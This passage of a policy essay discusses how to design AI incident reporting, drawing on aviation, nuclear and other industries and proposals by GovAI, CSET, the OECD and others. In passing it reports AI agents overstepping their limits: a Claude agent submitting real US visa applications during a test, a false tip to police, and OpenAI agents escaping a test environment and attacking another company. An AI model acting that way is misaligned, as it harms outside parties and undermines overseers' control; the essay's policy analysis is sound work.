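In most of the cases so far, the company behind the model held the evidence and was the first to decide whether to tell anyone else. The cases otherwise have little in common. A jailbreak that works on five chatbots requires a quick warning to five companies, while a break-in by AI agents requires investigators who can read the logs. A more unified system would therefore need common rules about what to report, what to record and what happens next, but it might not need a single office.

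### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven design choices:

| Choice | Options | Experience in other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Systems that do both are rare |
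| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Few systems accept both safety and rights incidents |
| Stage | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Many industries collect near misses, usually through voluntary reports |
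| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Legal duties mostly cover severe harm |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential (the recipient knows it but protects it) or anonymous | Companies with a legal duty seldom report anonymously |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Mature systems investigate, make changes and check that they worked |

Legal duties can change how companies behave. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that when US states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. Carmakers behaved similarly when the rules on defect documents were unclear.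 They denied that defects existed, and one later recalled cars for the fault investigators had identified. AI companies could use the exemptions for tests and research in the same way.

Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems and did not weigh the costs against the benefits. Their cases are therefore better evidence about how to design a system than about whether a new one would be worth building.

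### Why aviation keeps near-miss reports away from the regulator

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, but no other aircraft is nearby. The mistake might reveal a confusing procedure that will mislead other pilots. But if the pilot can report it only to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise him, he has a strong reason to keep quiet.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, pilots have less to fear from it, and it has less reason to discourage reports that might make the regulator look bad. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The FAA also involved the industry early in the system's design. The system received more than two million reports between 1975 and 2023, and some revealed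 hazards that no other source had shown.

Aviation handles serious events separately. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. A confidential report to NASA does not replace these mandatory reports, so the industry can learn from minor mistakes without giving up accountability for crashes.

US railways tried to copy this system and largely failed. NASA runs a confidential programme for them too, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI either. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share data about their models. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. AI failures also occur in hospitals, banks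 and schools, whereas aviation incidents mostly stay within one industry.

Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so a report without names or dates reveals little about who wrote it. A report about an unreleased model that took over its developer's servers could come from only a handful of companies, and perhaps from one small team. The FAA can also do without a pilot's report when it looks for violations, because controllers and flight recorders provide other evidence. A regulator that promised not to use an AI company's report might have no other evidence.

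### A trigger that includes near misses and internal use

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026. It wants companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable attribution of agents' actions, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Finally, it proposes testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly, and requiring developers to plan repairs, with checks that they carry out the repairs and share the lessons.

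Two papers by Dixon and Frase, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, overlap with this list. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) proposes three channels: mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and an easy way for the public, journalists and watchdogs to report. *AI Incidents* (2025) adds that the mandatory channel should cover near misses, such as a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when the junction is empty. Reports of hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event, would stay voluntary.

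Near misses are valuable partly because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Near misses can also show what prevented harm, such as a pharmacist questioning a dose.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues instead that near misses are better suited to voluntary sharing, because broad legal duties would bury the important reports. The Forum's members are AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that would have to file those reports. The paper is right to warn about vague definitions, and Wei and Heim reach the same conclusion. But the record of voluntary disclosure in 2026 is poor. Google,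 for example, told the public about its model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked.

Internal use matters at least as much as near misses. The Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach and the visa applications all involved tests or experimental models. Sidhu and colleagues limit their monitoring guidelines to systems already in use, so a company could follow them fully and still miss all three.

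A workable reporting trigger could combine two definitions of an incident. For ordinary products, companies would report harm and events that would have caused harm if chance or an outsider had not prevented it. For agents, companies would also report control incidents as the US federal guidance defines them, whether or not anyone came close to harm. To limit the burden, companies could report immediately when an agent affects an outside party and put minor internal cases in a monthly summary.

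### A minimum record and a shared identifier

Three of the proposals list fields for an incident report. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD's list, which has 29 fields chosen from 88 candidates gathered from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the reporter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

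| | OECD | CSET | "Open Problems" template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Included as hazards | Compulsory to report | Leaves the scope of legal duties open |
| System and version | Optional | Companies supply technical documents on the system, model and training data | Model name and version compulsory |
| Dates | First known occurrence, optional | Start and end | Start, detection and end, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
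| Cause | Link to the AI system compulsory, details optional | Technical and other factors | Suspected factors first, fuller analysis later |
| Severity | One scale, from hazard to disaster | Seven factors, such as duration and whether the harm can be undone | Number of people affected and economic damage |
| Reporter | Role, email and affiliation | May be anonymous under some schemes | Name, affiliation and role |
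| Identifier | None | None | Assigned by the office that receives the first report |

All three cover the system, the dates, the suspected cause, the type of harm and the people affected. They differ mainly in how much a reporter must supply at the start. A patient can complete the OECD's compulsory fields, but without the model's name an office cannot tell whether two patients used the same model. The technical documents CSET asks for would help an investigator, but only the developer can supply them, so Dixon and Frase suggest a shorter form for the public.

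The most practical answer, from Sidhu and colleagues, is to collect the information in stages. A company could send what it knows within days, mark the rest as unknown and complete the record later. But their template requires the reporter's name, which could deter an employee who fears being fired. How to rate severity is also unsettled. With a single scale, staff can sort reports quickly, but they have to rank a brief outage for a million people against a permanent injury to one person.

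The identifier in the "Open Problems" template links a reporter's first notice to later updates. It would not link a company's report in California to a victim's complaint in Belgium unless the offices receiving them agreed to recognise each other's identifiers. The first office to receive a report could assign the identifier, and any other office that learned of the same event could file its own records under it.

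Flaws would need numbers separate from those of incidents. If the records of two incidents pointed to one flaw number, an analyst could count the incidents correctly and still see the common cause. The identifier that the FLARE-AI site gives to flaw reports could serve as the flaw number. Shared numbers would also improve estimates of unrecorded incidents.

### A sample record

The visa applications filed by an Anthropic AI agent show who could complete such a record. Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) says the company made its disclosure on 9 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the disclosure also covered the visa forms. Cross (2026) describes the applications as incomplete in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*.

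In the table, "outsider" means someone who relies on published accounts, and "investigator" means an independent team with access to Anthropic's logs and staff. The office that received the first report would add the incident number.

| Field | Entry | Outsider | Company | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Near miss, and probably a control incident | Provisionally | Yes | Yes |
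| Dates | One application in May 2026 and 19 in August | Months only | Exact times | Exact times |
| Date of detection | Unknown, but no later than 9 October | No | Yes | Yes |
| Date of publication | 9 October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | A Claude model (version left blank) | Developer only | Yes | Yes |
| Setting | Internal test with live internet access | From the company's account | Yes | Yes |
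| What happened | A practice visa form failed to load, and the model submitted the real one | From the company's account | Yes | Yes |
| Affected party | US State Department | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | None known; nobody had processed the applications | Partly | Partly | Yes, with the department's records |
| Suspected cause | The failed practice form and open internet access (estimated) | Partly | Yes | Yes |
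| Prompts and written reasoning | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extent of the search for similar cases | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution of training | Unknown | No | Possibly | Possibly, with training data |
| Corrective action | Internal tests lose live internet access until monitoring improves | From the company's account | Yes | Yes, and can check it |

An outsider can fill in much of the record, but mostly by copying from Anthropic. The State Department had the applications, but it may have had no way to tell that an AI model had sent them. Hugging Face had the same problem in July. GovAI's recommendation on attribution addresses this problem.

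Incident reports should have a separate field for the search for similar cases. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, questioned Anthropic about three earlier incidents. According to a letter from his office, the company did not fully explain which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the review overlooked the visa application in May or never included it.

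### Routing reports between authorities

People usually report a faulty product to the business that supplied it. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with product problems went to the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, to the manufacturer 26 percent and to a government agency 10 percent. Many AI reports will therefore go to the wrong place first, and someone will have to pass them on.

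One model for how this can work is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency. By contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, and some of those requirements duplicate each other. A reporting system for AI incidents could give companies a single form and use software to send each office the fields its law requires, including the four offices that would need to be told about a serious incident in California, New York and Illinois.

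Routing reports across borders is harder because governments want to know about different things. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's August 2023 rules require companies to report "illegal content" to the government. That category can include speech that is legal elsewhere, so automatically exchanging full reports could expose users to punishment. It would be safer to share a description of the technical failure and leave out the conversation. Lawmakers or officials in Brazil and Canada have also proposed reporting duties, and more national definitions would mean more forms unless countries use a shared core set of fields.

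Nuclear power offers a model for this exchange. Countries generally need a national reporting system before they can join the International Atomic Energy Agency's incident reporting system. National systems handle most events and pass on those with lessons for other countries. Even a simple list of national contacts for AI incidents would help prevent delays like the one with OpenAI's Medicare notice.

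### Preserved evidence

Wei and Heim warn that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, so rules have to specify what they must keep. Sidhu and colleagues recommend records of inputs, outputs, the exact model version and its configuration, along with every later change to the model, its safeguards and its access to tools. The logs should reveal any tampering. After a serious incident, the company should also keep a usable copy of the model, because investigators need it to repeat experiments.

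How long companies keep logs matters as much as what they record. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost the record of the May visa application by the end of August. Companies still need to keep logs when they use automated monitoring. A study of generative AI cloud services found that people, not monitoring software, had reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

Keeping every record would put users' privacy at risk. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes still identify users. A reasonable compromise is to keep ordinary users' conversations for a short period, keep records of internal tests for much longer, and stop deleting relevant material once someone reports an incident.

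### Independent investigation

Dixon and Frase recommend an investigative agency like the NTSB. It could establish facts that nobody knows when the first report arrives, such as how many other people the AI system affected and why existing safeguards failed. GovAI would extend independent investigations to serious near misses.

The NTSB cannot regulate anyone. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to cooperate with it for that reason, and because they can take part in an investigation and see its evidence. An AI agency could also investigate without regulating, but it would need a legal right of access to logs, staff and models. Without that right, it would be in the same position as METR at OpenAI, where the company could exclude questions about training.

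The agency could investigate only a small share of reports. It might choose cases that involved severe harm or a new kind of behaviour, or that resembled events at other companies. It would also need people who can interpret model transcripts, and many of them work for the companies it would investigate. Conflict-of-interest rules would help, but they would leave even fewer candidates.

### Protection for people and companies that report

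Employees are often the first to see an incident, but fear of retaliation keeps many people from reporting. Wei and Heim note that this fear can persist even in anonymous systems, and that anonymity makes it harder for investigators to follow up. A confidential channel outside the company is probably the better default, with anonymity as an option. The channel also needs a legal ban on retaliation, since a small team may easily guess who reported.

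Companies want a different kind of protection, a safe harbour for firms that report themselves. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey did not measure whether physicians actually reported more, and a company with lawyers and shareholders may behave differently.

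A broad safe harbour would invite abuse. Manufacturers have used confidential settlements and protective orders to hide product defects, and an AI company might report an incident mainly to escape a penalty. The protection should therefore cover the report but not the incident itself. Suppose a company tells a regulator within 72 hours that its agent has accessed a hospital's records. The regulator could agree not to treat the notice as an admission and not to fine the company for honest mistakes in it. Patients could still sue, courts could order the company to produce its logs, and the protection would end if the company had hidden what it knew.

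The Frontier Model Forum wants similar protection for exchanges between companies, so that sharing a finding does not itself create a duty to report. That is reasonable for a newly discovered weakness. But if the finding describes an event the law already covers, telling a competitor about it should not remove the duty to tell the authorities. GovAI's proposal to test safe harbours before making them permanent is sensible, because nobody yet knows how AI companies would respond.

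### Follow-up that spreads the lessons

Publicity can achieve little without follow-up, as the summer of 2026 showed. By late July, it was public knowledge that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Yet in August, a model at Anthropic submitted 19 visa applications from a test with live internet access. Anthropic evidently had not checked every test in response to the July news. A more specific notice might have helped, such as one asking each developer to confirm within two weeks that its practice websites could not send a model to real ones.

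GovAI proposes requiring developers to plan repairs and checking that they carry them out. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further and proposes that a government agency help amend companies' security and safety procedures after an incident. This could spread fixes quickly, but also mistaken instructions, so the agency should generally require a result and let each company decide how to achieve it.

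Companies already share some lessons privately. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements at member companies but does not say what those improvements were. The arrangement leaves out smaller developers and the public, so it can complement published lessons but not replace them.

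Follow-up can also inform international rules. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which summarises an international meeting, argues that incident data could help governments define and enforce "red lines", meaning AI uses or behaviours they consider unacceptable. To do this, governments would need evidence about what systems did, as well as companies' promises about what they will do.

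### One database or several

In a central system, one organisation would receive every full report, assign identifiers and look for patterns. In a federated system, separate bodies would keep their own reports but share a format and identifiers. CSET uses "federated" more narrowly, to mean a system in which one authority sets minimum requirements and other bodies adapt them.

A central database makes it easier to spot two reports of the same flaw. A federated system makes better use of existing expertise, since a medical regulator understands a dosing error better than a general AI office would. A small shared index could provide most of the benefit of a central database. It would list each incident's number, date, system, type and responsible office, but leave out transcripts and instructions for an attack.

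**Leaked hazards.** A central database would attract thieves, as a disclosure hub would. Splitting it up changes the risk but does not remove it. Suppose each office has a 2 percent chance of a break-in each year. With ten independent offices, the chance of at least one break-in is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

If the reports are spread evenly, each break-in exposes only a tenth of them, so the average loss is the same as with one database. The federated system avoids losing everything at once, but one leak may still be enough to spread an attack that works on many models. The objection therefore still applies to both designs. The best defence is to keep the most dangerous details in as few places as possible and delete them once they are no longer needed.

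One objection is that liability discourages candour. A safe harbour partly answers this, and it is simplest to provide when one law covers one database. In a federated system, a report protected in one country might become evidence in another. Offices could agree to share reports only with authorities that offer the same protection, but a foreign court might not respect that agreement. The objection therefore remains strong for reports that cross borders, and companies will probably keep their first notices brief.

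Near-miss reports could overload the office. If it receives 50 reports of harm a year and near misses are 300 times as common, it could receive another 15,000 reports. At two hours each, they would occupy about 17 full-time staff. That is a lot for a new office, but ASRS has averaged more than 40,000 reports a year. Software could group similar reports, and monthly summaries would reduce the number further. The Frontier Model Forum is right that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the ability to respond. The risk of overload is a good reason to fund the office properly and start gradually, but not to ignore near misses.

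A worldwide database in the United States would give the US government a detailed list of weaknesses in other countries' AI systems. Officials could use those weaknesses for espionage, favour domestic companies or hide failures in their own agencies. This is a decisive objection to a single global database under national control, but a weaker one to a federated system, because no government could quietly erase a record that several offices held. A federated system still could not force a government to share, and the countries where the leading developers are based would control much of the evidence. Companies could also capture their regulators, a concern Wei and Heim raise about copying the FAA's close relationship with the aviation industry.

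A single national law would prevent states from trying different deadlines, triggers and audits. Researchers compared states with different laws to find that breach reports reduced identity theft. But states can share a reporting format without having identical laws. California could keep its 15-day deadline and New York its 72-hour one. If both recorded incidents the same way, researchers could learn which deadline produced faster warnings and which produced better reports.
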